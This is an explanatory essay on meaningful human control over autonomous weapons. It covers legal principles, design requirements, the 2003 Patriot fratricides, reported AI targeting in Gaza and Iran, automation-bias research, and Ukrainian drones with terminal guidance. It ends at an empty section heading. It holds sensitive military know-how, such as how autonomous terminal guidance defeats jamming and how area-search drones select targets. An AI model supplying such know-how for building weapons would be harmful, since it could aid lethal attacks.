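# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons: fast hardware, slow treaties, and how promises could be checked

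## What meaningful human control means, and how it can be built into a weapon

Meaningful human control is the principle that people must keep control over each use of force by weapons that can find and attack targets on their own. Their control is meaningful only if they understand the weapon and the situation, can limit or stop the attack, and answer for the result. The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013. Diplomats have debated autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, and researchers have applied the idea to automated cars and surgical robots. Drafts in Geneva have also used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the United States Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". None of the three phrases specifies exactly what a person has to know, decide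 and be able to stop.

### What an autonomous weapon does between launch and impact

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention in those tasks. *Filling the Empty Box*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), finds that the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, share this core definition. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, classes the landmine as arguably one of the oldest and crudest examples.

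A loitering munition is an explosive drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target. Suppose an army has one for attacking air-defence radars (a composite for illustration, not a particular product), and an officer wants the radars in a valley destroyed before an air raid. The crew loads a target profile, which is a technical description of what to hit, in this case the radio signature of one type of military radar. They mark out a search area, set a forty-minute limit and launch. After launch, the crew makes no more choices. The munition circles over the valley while its receiver compares each signal with the profile. In the twenty-fifth minute a signal matches. The software locates the source and steers the munition into a dive, and the warhead explodes on impact.

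Nobody in the crew chose that radar, or when and where to strike it. The ICRC (2021) built its position on autonomous weapons around the fact that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. If a family took shelter beside the radar in the twentieth minute, the officer had made the decision without taking them into account.

A remotely piloted drone may look like an autonomous weapon from the ground, and it may hold its own course and height, but a person looks at a particular target and gives the command to fire. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) quotes the British government as saying that the weapons on its Reaper drones depend on commands from the flight crew. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets for a person to approve or reject. It carries no weapon, so somebody still has to send an aircraft or a gun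 crew. The person formally selects the target, but how much control this gives them depends on how the approval works in practice.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand classifies weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of detecting, selecting and striking targets. With a human in the loop, the weapon doesn't fire until a person acts on the particular target. With a human on the loop, the weapon can strike by itself while a person watches and can veto the strike or switch the weapon off. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon after activation, or nobody can intervene.

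These labels describe a person's role, which the person may perform badly. Boulanin and colleagues draw on a more detailed scheme by Daniele Amoroso and others, with four arrangements: the user picks every target; the user chooses from a list the machine offers; the user approves a single target the machine picks; or the machine picks a target and strikes unless the user vetoes. Choosing from a list and approving a proposal both put a human in the loop. Yet if the human only rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, Boulanin and colleagues write, the result could be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

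The main things the labels leave out are time and information. An operator may see live video of a target and its surroundings, or only a dot on a radar screen. The delay between the operator's command and the weapon's response can run from milliseconds to minutes. Attention fades over a long watch, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An operator who sees only a dot and has five seconds to decide therefore controls very little, despite being in the loop. A commander may have a good deal more control over an unsupervised weapon if she sends it against warships for ten minutes in a patch of sea that she knows to be empty of other shipping, even though she is out of the loop.

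### Three rules about attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs every weapon, autonomous or not. The argument over autonomous weapons mostly concerns three of its rules. Distinction allows attackers to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits them from launching an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or that the harm would be disproportionate.

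None of these can be settled once for a whole class of targets. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A house full of enemy soldiers stops being a target when they leave. The proportionality rule has no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, so somebody has to weigh them in each case. An attacker who must limit a weapon's effects has to be able to foresee them, which is hard when the time and place of the strike are unknown.

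*Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper by Article 36 (2016), concludes that a machine may not go on from one attack to another without a new human judgement each time. The paper reasons that the law places obligations on people, and that these obligations apply to each attack. A machine that fires at a certain heat pattern is running a process that a commander took into account when judging the attack, not applying a legal rule itself.

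How much one human decision can cover then depends on what counts as "an attack". If an officer could call a month-long sweep of a province one attack, a single approval would cover hundreds of explosions, and Article 36 feared that autonomy would stretch the concept in this way. Lawyers also disagree about when an attack begins. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on anyone or anything in the area that fits the profile is in danger. On their reading, the officer in the radar example must be able, at launch, to judge the whole valley for the full forty minutes.

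Other lawyers see no built-in limit here. They think the obstacle is technical, and that a good enough machine would need less human control during the attack. Boulanin and colleagues heard both views at an expert workshop in June 2019, and a year after their study, SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) still described the limits set by existing law as open to debate in key respects. The disagreement matters a great deal for treaty drafters but less for designers, because both sides at the workshop accepted the same three kinds of control as a minimum: over the weapon's settings, over the environment of use, and through the interaction of human and machine.

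### Where the phrase comes from, and what theorists made of it

In 2011 a British Ministry of Defence doctrine note said that letting an aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without human authorisation, would be "only a small technical step" from existing practice, and would be lawful if the system assessed the legal principles properly. In March 2013 a minister promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 responded in April with the paper that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", which called for such control over individual attacks. The paper says that operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing each target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. It also says that a person must start the attack by a positive action, and that those who assess the information and carry out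 the attack must be accountable for what happens.

The government's answer shows why the word "meaningful" was there. In a House of Commons debate that June, reproduced as Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister said that a person always sets the parameters when a defensive system runs in automatic mode. Article 36 had already rejected that as a test. Humans set at least some parameters for every weapon anyone imagines, so the test would exclude nothing.

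As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, people often left out what was to be controlled. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that speakers might mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks, and urged them to say which. In a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre found two schools of thought on the legal status of meaningful human control. One treated it as a guide to designing and using weapons so that they comply with existing law, while the other wanted states to recognise it as a new legal principle alongside the existing ones. Horowitz and Scharre added weapon testing and operator training to the requirements for control.

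Roff and Moyes (2016) started from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats in Geneva. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer suggests it, without awareness of what is going on, does not exercise substantive control. They derived four elements of meaningful human control from these premises: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human action with the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability. They divided the work of ensuring control into the periods before, during and after an attack, so it involves designers and investigators as well as operators.

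Some campaigners went further and made the phrase part of the weapon's definition. Human Rights Watch (2016) described fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. This definition is useful for a ban, but it makes a weapon's category depend on whether human control is meaningful, which is the question in dispute. The functional definition used above lets us ask how well people control any autonomous weapon.

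Philosophers approached the phrase through theories of free will and moral responsibility. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such control, which *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) restates for engineers. The tracking condition requires the system, meaning the machine and the people around it, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, much as a column of mercury responds to temperature. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of its capabilities and possible effects.

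The radar-hunting munition can fail both conditions. An ambulance parked next to the radar is a reason to hold fire, but a munition that senses only radio signals cannot detect the ambulance, so by itself it fails to track that reason. With a camera, a link and a crew that has time to abort, the whole arrangement may pass. Tracing fails if the officer believes that the profile matches only one military radar, the programmer knows that it also matches a civilian weather radar, and neither has told the other. On this account, human approval before each shot is not the measure of control, because a weapon might satisfy both conditions without it and an operator who approves targets blindly satisfies neither.

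Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four design properties. A system needs an explicit boundary around the situations in which it can operate and ought to operate. Its people and its software need compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. Nobody should carry more responsibility than they have authority, or hold more authority than they have ability:

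responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Finally, designers must link each action of the machine to the human decisions behind it, so people have to log those decisions. The inequality is the most useful of these requirements for weapons, because it shows why it is wrong to blame an operator who had the authority to veto but only three seconds to do so. The group worked with automated cars and hiring software, not weapons, and conceded that moral boundaries stay blurred and that checking them never gives a simple yes or no.

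### Requirements an engineer could test

Boulanin and colleagues come closest to specifying meaningful human control. Their overall standard requires users to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the particular environment and to exercise judgement and intent in each attack. They set no thresholds for passing, and they doubt that states should write technical detail into international rules, but a procurement office needs both. Their control measures, Article 36's elements and the logging that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call for together give eight requirements, each of which suggests a test.

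Target type comes first because a sensor can recognise some lawful targets far better than others. A missile or warship is military by nature, while a bridge or lorry is military only by its use, which can change within the hour. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature and to prohibit those that target people. Testers can show the sensor lawful targets, civilian lookalikes and decoys, and count the false matches.

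According to Article 36's 2016 paper, a larger area and a longer operation reduce predictability, and therefore control, when environments are equally complex. This is the reason for limiting both, though a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small town. Testers check that the weapon stops searching at the boundary and at the time limit, even when an enemy jams satellite navigation. The number of attacks should also be limited, and testers check that the system cannot strike again, or hand a target to another munition, until a person has made a new decision.

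Predictability depends partly on how a weapon performs in engineering tests and partly on what its users believe it will do. Complete predictability is impossible, as Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge, but trained operators can forecast what the weapon will do in a set of scenarios, and testers can compare the forecasts with the results. Software that keeps adapting its choice of targets after launch would do badly in such a comparison, because trials before launch can't cover how it may later behave.

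The interface has to show the target, its surroundings and the system's confidence in the match, and user trials should run at the workload of a real operation. Crew size matters too. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots, proposed a formula for safe staffing:

N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Here N_h is the number of people, N_v is the number of vehicles and N_p is the number of payloads they carry. The formula also adds one safety officer. One munition with one warhead therefore needs three people, and ten such munitions need twenty-one. That ratio uses up much of the manpower that autonomy is meant to save, but it rests on a finding that is hard to dispute, which is that one person cannot watch the target, the surroundings and the state of the machine at once.

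A means to stop an attack can be tested with a stopwatch. An abort works only if the total time to notice a problem, decide, and send the command over the link is shorter than the time left before impact. If the weapon's dive lasts twelve seconds and the crew needs eight to notice and decide, a command delayed two seconds by the link arrives in time, but one delayed five seconds arrives after impact. The last requirement is a record of who decided what, and on which information. It can be tested by giving the log to an investigator who was not there and seeing whether she can reconstruct the attack.

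For the radar-hunting munition, the requirements divide among hardware, software and orders roughly as follows.

| Requirement | Hardware | Software | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Receiver for military radar bands only | Profile of named radar types; no-strike list | Which profiles the crew may load |
| Area | Range of the airframe | Boundary that ends the search | Where the search area lies, and who has checked it for civilians |
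| Duration | Fuel or battery | Timer | How long the intelligence stays good |
| Number of attacks | A single warhead | No passing of targets to other munitions | How many munitions the crew may launch at once |
| Predictable behaviour | Sensor with known error rates | Fixed version, no learning after launch | Use only in conditions that the trials covered |
| Interface | Camera and data link | Display of the match, its surroundings and the confidence level | Crew size, training and length of watch |
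| Means to stop | Link, and a fuze that the crew can disarm | Abort command; automatic abort if the link fails | Who must abort, and on what grounds |
| Record | Storage at the ground station, since the munition destroys itself | Time-stamped log of commands and sensor data | Who keeps the log and who may read it |

The columns differ in how easily an army can change them. Swapping a receiver requires a workshop, changing the target profile requires a software update, and extending the search time may require only a radio call. Two armies could therefore own the same munition and exercise very different degrees of control over it. Jamming makes the software column more important than it looks. Once the enemy cuts the link, nobody is supervising the weapon, and a setting that somebody chose months earlier determines whether it abandons the attack or carries on. For this reason, Boulanin and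 colleagues insist on combining several kinds of control, and they argue that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use.

### Is the phrase too vague to build to?

Critics call meaningful human control ill-defined, and some of its supporters partly agree. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit the phrase with a "constructive ambiguity" that helped states talk to each other, but treat it as a placeholder that still needs precise content. The complaint is fair in practice, because an engineer who reads only the phrase cannot tell whether a weapon's search may last ten minutes or sixty.

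Article 36 first replied that other adjectives do no better. "Appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" also need defining. The better reply is that legal terms can gain specific meaning through use. "Reasonable" care had no fixed content until courts had applied it to many drivers, doctors and builders. IHL itself uses words such as "feasible" and "excessive", and armies train officers to apply them. In its 2013 paper, Article 36 described the law as something people develop by arguing over its terms, acting within them and reacting to what others do. On this view, the list of requirements makes the phrase specific, and the numbers are set later for each weapon.

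That answers the charge about meaning, but it assumes that people can see the cases. A court that finds a driver careless publishes its reasons. Numerical limits for a weapon would naturally be set in the weapon review, the legal check a state makes before fielding it. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) considered strengthening these reviews so that they assess the capacity for human control. But Britain does not publish its reviews, and it keeps its rules of engagement confidential. If one ministry's lawyers allow a weapon to search for forty minutes and another's allow only ten, neither will learn of the other's limit, and their decisions will not lead to a shared standard.

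## Human approval without control: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Lavender targeting system

Armies seldom publish the limits they set for their weapons, but they sometimes publish an inquiry when a weapon kills people on their own side. Two accidents in the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq led to such inquiries. American Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases, human operators had the means to stop the attack.

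Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and radar tracks are easier to confuse. Hawley warned about the human problems of automated air defence in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the Army went on relying on the automatic mode.

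### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado began descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew below was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their radar screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them.

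The crew's main check was IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a ground station sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply. Its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, which gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. A wider picture of the airspace might have exposed the mistake, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

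The IFF check added less than the crew may have supposed, because Patriot's software already used a missing IFF reply, along with the flight profile and other signs, to recognise missiles. The flight profile was weak evidence too, because the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Waiting would have been a better check, since the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

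A Pentagon news item, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), reported that US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement but counted those rules among eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and how the Army used it. Changes to Patriot were up to the Americans, and the board's published recommendations mostly address what Britain could change, such as research into IFF failures and closer airspace planning. The head of RAF Strike Command added an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

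### The F/A-18

According to Hawley, batteries kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a second check before each shot.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. Hawley says the track was false and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the crews to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile, found none, and hit the F/A-18 instead.

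The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, from Central Command. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Reports from each site made operators at the others more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The two accounts also differ on blame. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not abort the shot after launch, while Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. The board's recommendation may not have been carried out.

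The public record does not settle which account is right. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the Pentagon, says that the data were often insufficient to determine exact causes. False tracks were a familiar problem. A press account in the AI Incident Database, an online archive, describes Patriot operators who saw "spurious targets" labelled as ballistic missiles and wondered whether they were real. In both accounts of the shootdown, the display showed a missile that did not exist, and the second look did not stop the shot. If Hawley is right, this was because the control meant to delay a shot also triggered it, and the tactical director had the authority to stop the attack but lacked the understanding he needed to use it.

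The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and said that it suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. If the software had misclassified only one friendly flight in 4,000 as a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms over the campaign, against nine real missiles, so more than half of its alarms would have been wrong. An operator who has learned that the system is almost always right about each aircraft will badly overestimate how often its alarms are right.

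The panel recommended repairs to IFF, better sharing of radar data, and more operator oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. Hawley reports that the Army added false tracks to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The Air Force kept the authority to approve shots. But training did not get much longer, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not go as planned.

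### Lavender

A Patriot crew has a minute to decide because a missile may be coming, but an officer choosing a house to bomb usually has longer. *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, described how Israeli officers used that time early in the war in Gaza. It relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who said they had worked with the army's AI targeting tools.

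Lavender is a decision-support system, and by this account humans approved the strikes. The software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as their communication patterns, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People above a threshold became potential targets. Four of the officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. Lowering the threshold produced more targets, and one senior officer said the army did this on days when it ran short.

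About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, officers only had to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, usually listening to a voice, and added no value "apart from being a stamp of approval". A strike still required a separate estimate of civilian harm.

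If one in ten of the 37,000 people on the list had no link to the armed groups, that was 3,700 people. The real figure could be lower or higher, because the sample was small, the threshold changed, and officers disagreed about who counted as a member of Hamas. The check could not find most of these errors, since a policeman, or a man who had been given a militant's old phone, would pass it. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could have approved all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks.

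The Israeli military, the IDF, denies the central claims. In a statement to the Guardian, it called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it holds no list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

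Outsiders can't settle the dispute. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully test the claims without access to Israeli systems. Parts of the two accounts are compatible, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The IDF's denial of any predictive AI is harder to accept, because +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that ranks people by their likeness to known militants. The lecture supports the claim that such a tool existed, but the claim about 20 seconds rests on the officers'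 word.

### Targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States used AI on a larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system like Lavender, built by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, proposes targets and matches them with weapons. A Central Command spokesman confirmed the use of AI tools and said they help soldiers make "smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*.

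O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites the Washington Post for the first figure. It is less certain how much of the pace was due to Maven. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance, and Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) says only that a central role "can be assumed". Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked as programmed but that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

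The worst reported civilian incident was a strike on a girls' school in Minab. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American press reports, says that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that an American Tomahawk missile had probably hit the school and killed more than 165 people. Unnamed sources blamed outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images showed that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's opinion that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but none of these reports establishes that Maven proposed the school. A person working from an old file could have made the same mistake, and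 a recent photograph would have revealed it to anyone with the time and duty to check.

The pace alone doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but planners may have prepared many of them before the war. Money.bg also repeats a claim that about 20 people now do work that once took 2,000 analysts. If 20 people had been on duty around the clock, each target could have had nearly 29 minutes of one person's attention. To judge the review, outsiders would need to know how many people did it and what they checked.

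### Experiments on automation bias

The officers' accounts of Lavender fit what psychologists have found in the laboratory. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that alerted them to most, but not all, important events. Students using the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% of the same events for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although their gauges showed that it was wrong.

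*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested a task closer to the one Patriot crews faced. In this survey experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to the AI's advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. These results make a short course on AI look like a poor safeguard. They don't prove that such a course would make an operator more prone to automation bias, because the experiment could randomly assign the source of advice but not what participants already knew.

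*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, simulated drone strikes. Volunteers saw a rapid series of images of enemies and civilians, classified one of them, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they usually reversed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

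None of the three experiments tested serving crews, who have more training than students and volunteers but also face more danger and fatigue. For Patriot, there is at least Hawley's testimony that people are very poor at supervising a machine that seldom needs them. He quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### How many targets one person can review

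Time sets a limit that no amount of training removes. If an operator needs t seconds to judge a target, and n targets arrive each minute, real review of every target requires

n × t ≤ 60

If t is 20 seconds, the figure from the Lavender report, reviewing two targets a minute takes 40 seconds of every minute. Ten targets a minute require 200 seconds of review. One operator can judge only three of them, so after an hour 420 targets are waiting. The army can slow the machine down, employ at least four operators, or cut the time per target to six seconds. The last option is the most tempting because it needs no extra operators, doesn't slow the machine, and still leaves every approval on record.

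A person would also need more than twenty seconds to review a target properly. Suppose it takes five minutes to compare a recent image with the file, ask who lives in the building and weigh the likely civilian harm. One person could then review 12 targets an hour, and would need 83 hours to review the thousand targets of the first day in Iran.

Meeting the limit does not guarantee control. The Patriot crew were within it, with one track and about a minute to decide, but they had no independent information to use. The Lavender officer described approving "dozens" of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled his day, he had time to examine each target for much longer, but the army did not require it. Human approval therefore secures control only if the person approving has enough time, evidence that the machine has not already used, and real freedom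 to refuse. Designers can provide the first two by capping the rate of proposals and showing the source and date of each piece of evidence. The third depends on commanders, because an officer under constant pressure for more targets will learn to approve them.

Testers can check for all three by planting known errors among the proposals during exercises and counting how many the operators reject. If operators approve nearly every planted error, the machine is making the decision.

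### Would a faster machine make fewer mistakes?

Some soldiers would accept that result. The senior officer who described the 20-second check told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Tired, frightened and grieving people do make terrible decisions. According to Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, operators at three posts persuaded each other to make one.

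The argument is strongest for missile defence. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. Despite his warnings, Hawley thinks that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm human operators and that defending against one requires a high degree of automation. The same software did badly when it had to pick out a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights. Whether the machine outperforms the crew depends on the task and the surroundings, so an army has to test machine and crew under the conditions in which it will fight.

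There is little public evidence that machines are better than human analysts at selecting people and buildings as targets. Lavender's reported 90% accuracy came from the army's own sample, with no error rate for analysts using the older, slower method. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, found no evidence that early American military AI reduced harm in Somalia. Civilian harm there rose after the AI was introduced, though the rise does not by itself show that AI was the cause. Machine errors can also spread further than human ones, because a badly chosen threshold repeats the same mistake across thousands of files. Even a low error rate in identifying militants would leave open whether a strike on a particular house, with a family inside, is proportionate.

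This argument also undermines the hurried human approval it is used to defend. If the machine decides better than the crew, that approval adds little except a person to blame for mistakes. An army that believes the machine decides better should say that the machine selects the targets, publish the tests that justify its confidence, and accept whatever limits apply to autonomous weapons.

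## Drones that finish the attack themselves: Ukraine and Russia, 2023 to 2026

Russia and Ukraine have both given their drones more autonomy, mainly because radio links fail. The typical strike weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that carries explosives. Its pilot steers it into the target by watching live video from its camera, so the link has to work until impact.

### Why jamming rewards autonomy

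A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies a drone uses and drowns out the pilot's commands. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so the link tends to fail when the drone is seconds from its target. Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones too. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes both problems. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed Ukrainian officers, drone operators and manufacturers for it.

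Even without jamming, a drone loses radio contact when it dives behind a hill or a building. The signal can also lag by two to three seconds, long enough for a truck at 60 km/h to travel 33 to 50 metres. Operators told Bondar that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually reach only 30 to 50%.

Software that flies the last few hundred metres means the drone doesn't need a link to its pilot where that link is weakest. If the pilot can hand control to the software 500 metres from the target, a jammer at the target with a range of 300 metres no longer stops the attack.

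A drone can also resist jamming by trailing a thin optical fibre that carries the video and commands, which keeps the pilot in control until impact. Bondar (2026) notes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the cable's weight reduces payload and endurance. Fibre has also become scarce. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Kyiv guidance company The Fourth Law, said in *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified* that the shortage was pushing manufacturers and army units towards autonomous guidance. His claim is plausible, though he has an interest in making it, and it would mean that armies give up control over the last stretch partly to save money and weight.

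### The moment the pilot's choice ends

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last part of its attack without an operator. The Fourth Law's version, the TFL-1, consists of a camera and a small computer board that fit on most common FPV drones. Azhnyuk previously made cameras that let owners watch their pets and throw them treats, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). An attack with the module runs roughly as follows:

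1. The pilot flies the drone to the area by video and looks for a target.
2. The pilot finds a truck in a zoomed part of the picture and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck, and the onboard computer takes over the flying.
3. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame while another controls the flight. A neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline.
4. As long as the link holds, the pilot can move the aim point or correct the attack.
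5. A jammer or a hill cuts the link. The drone keeps following the truck and strikes it.

The pilot selects the target by flipping the switch, and can change that choice only while the link holds. At 100 km/h, a plausible speed for such a drone, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds, but a chase can take much longer. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* reports that the Kolibri 10 Advance, a July 2026 drone with the TFL-1, has a lock-on range of up to one kilometre and a top target speed of 80 km/h. If a truck is driving away at that speed, a drone flying at 100 km/h gains on it at only 20 km/h and needs three minutes to close a one-kilometre gap. By then the truck has driven four kilometres, perhaps into a village, and nobody can call the drone off if the link has failed.

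A person still identifies and selects the target for a drone of this kind, so it is not an autonomous weapon system. Since the 1990s, infantry have fired missiles, such as the American Javelin, that home in on a marked target. Ukraine used terminal guidance on 1 June 2025 in Operation Spiderweb, when 117 drones attacked Russian air bases. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* reports that people chose the targets but that a drone could finish its strike alone once it had locked on.

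With a drone that searches an area, a person makes the last choice much earlier. Before launch, somebody marks a zone on a map and lists the classes of object to attack, such as tanks or artillery. The drone flies there and runs its camera images through a detector, a neural network that gives each object it finds a class and a confidence score. The drone attacks if an object's class is on the list and its score is above a threshold somebody set in advance. No person sees the target before the strike. If the zone is 40 kilometres away and the drone flies at 60 km/h, the last human choice comes 40 minutes before the search begins. As with the radar-hunting munition, the officer who launches the drone has to judge a whole area in advance, but this weapon has to distinguish tanks from tractors rather than one radio signal from another.

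### What the armies have bought

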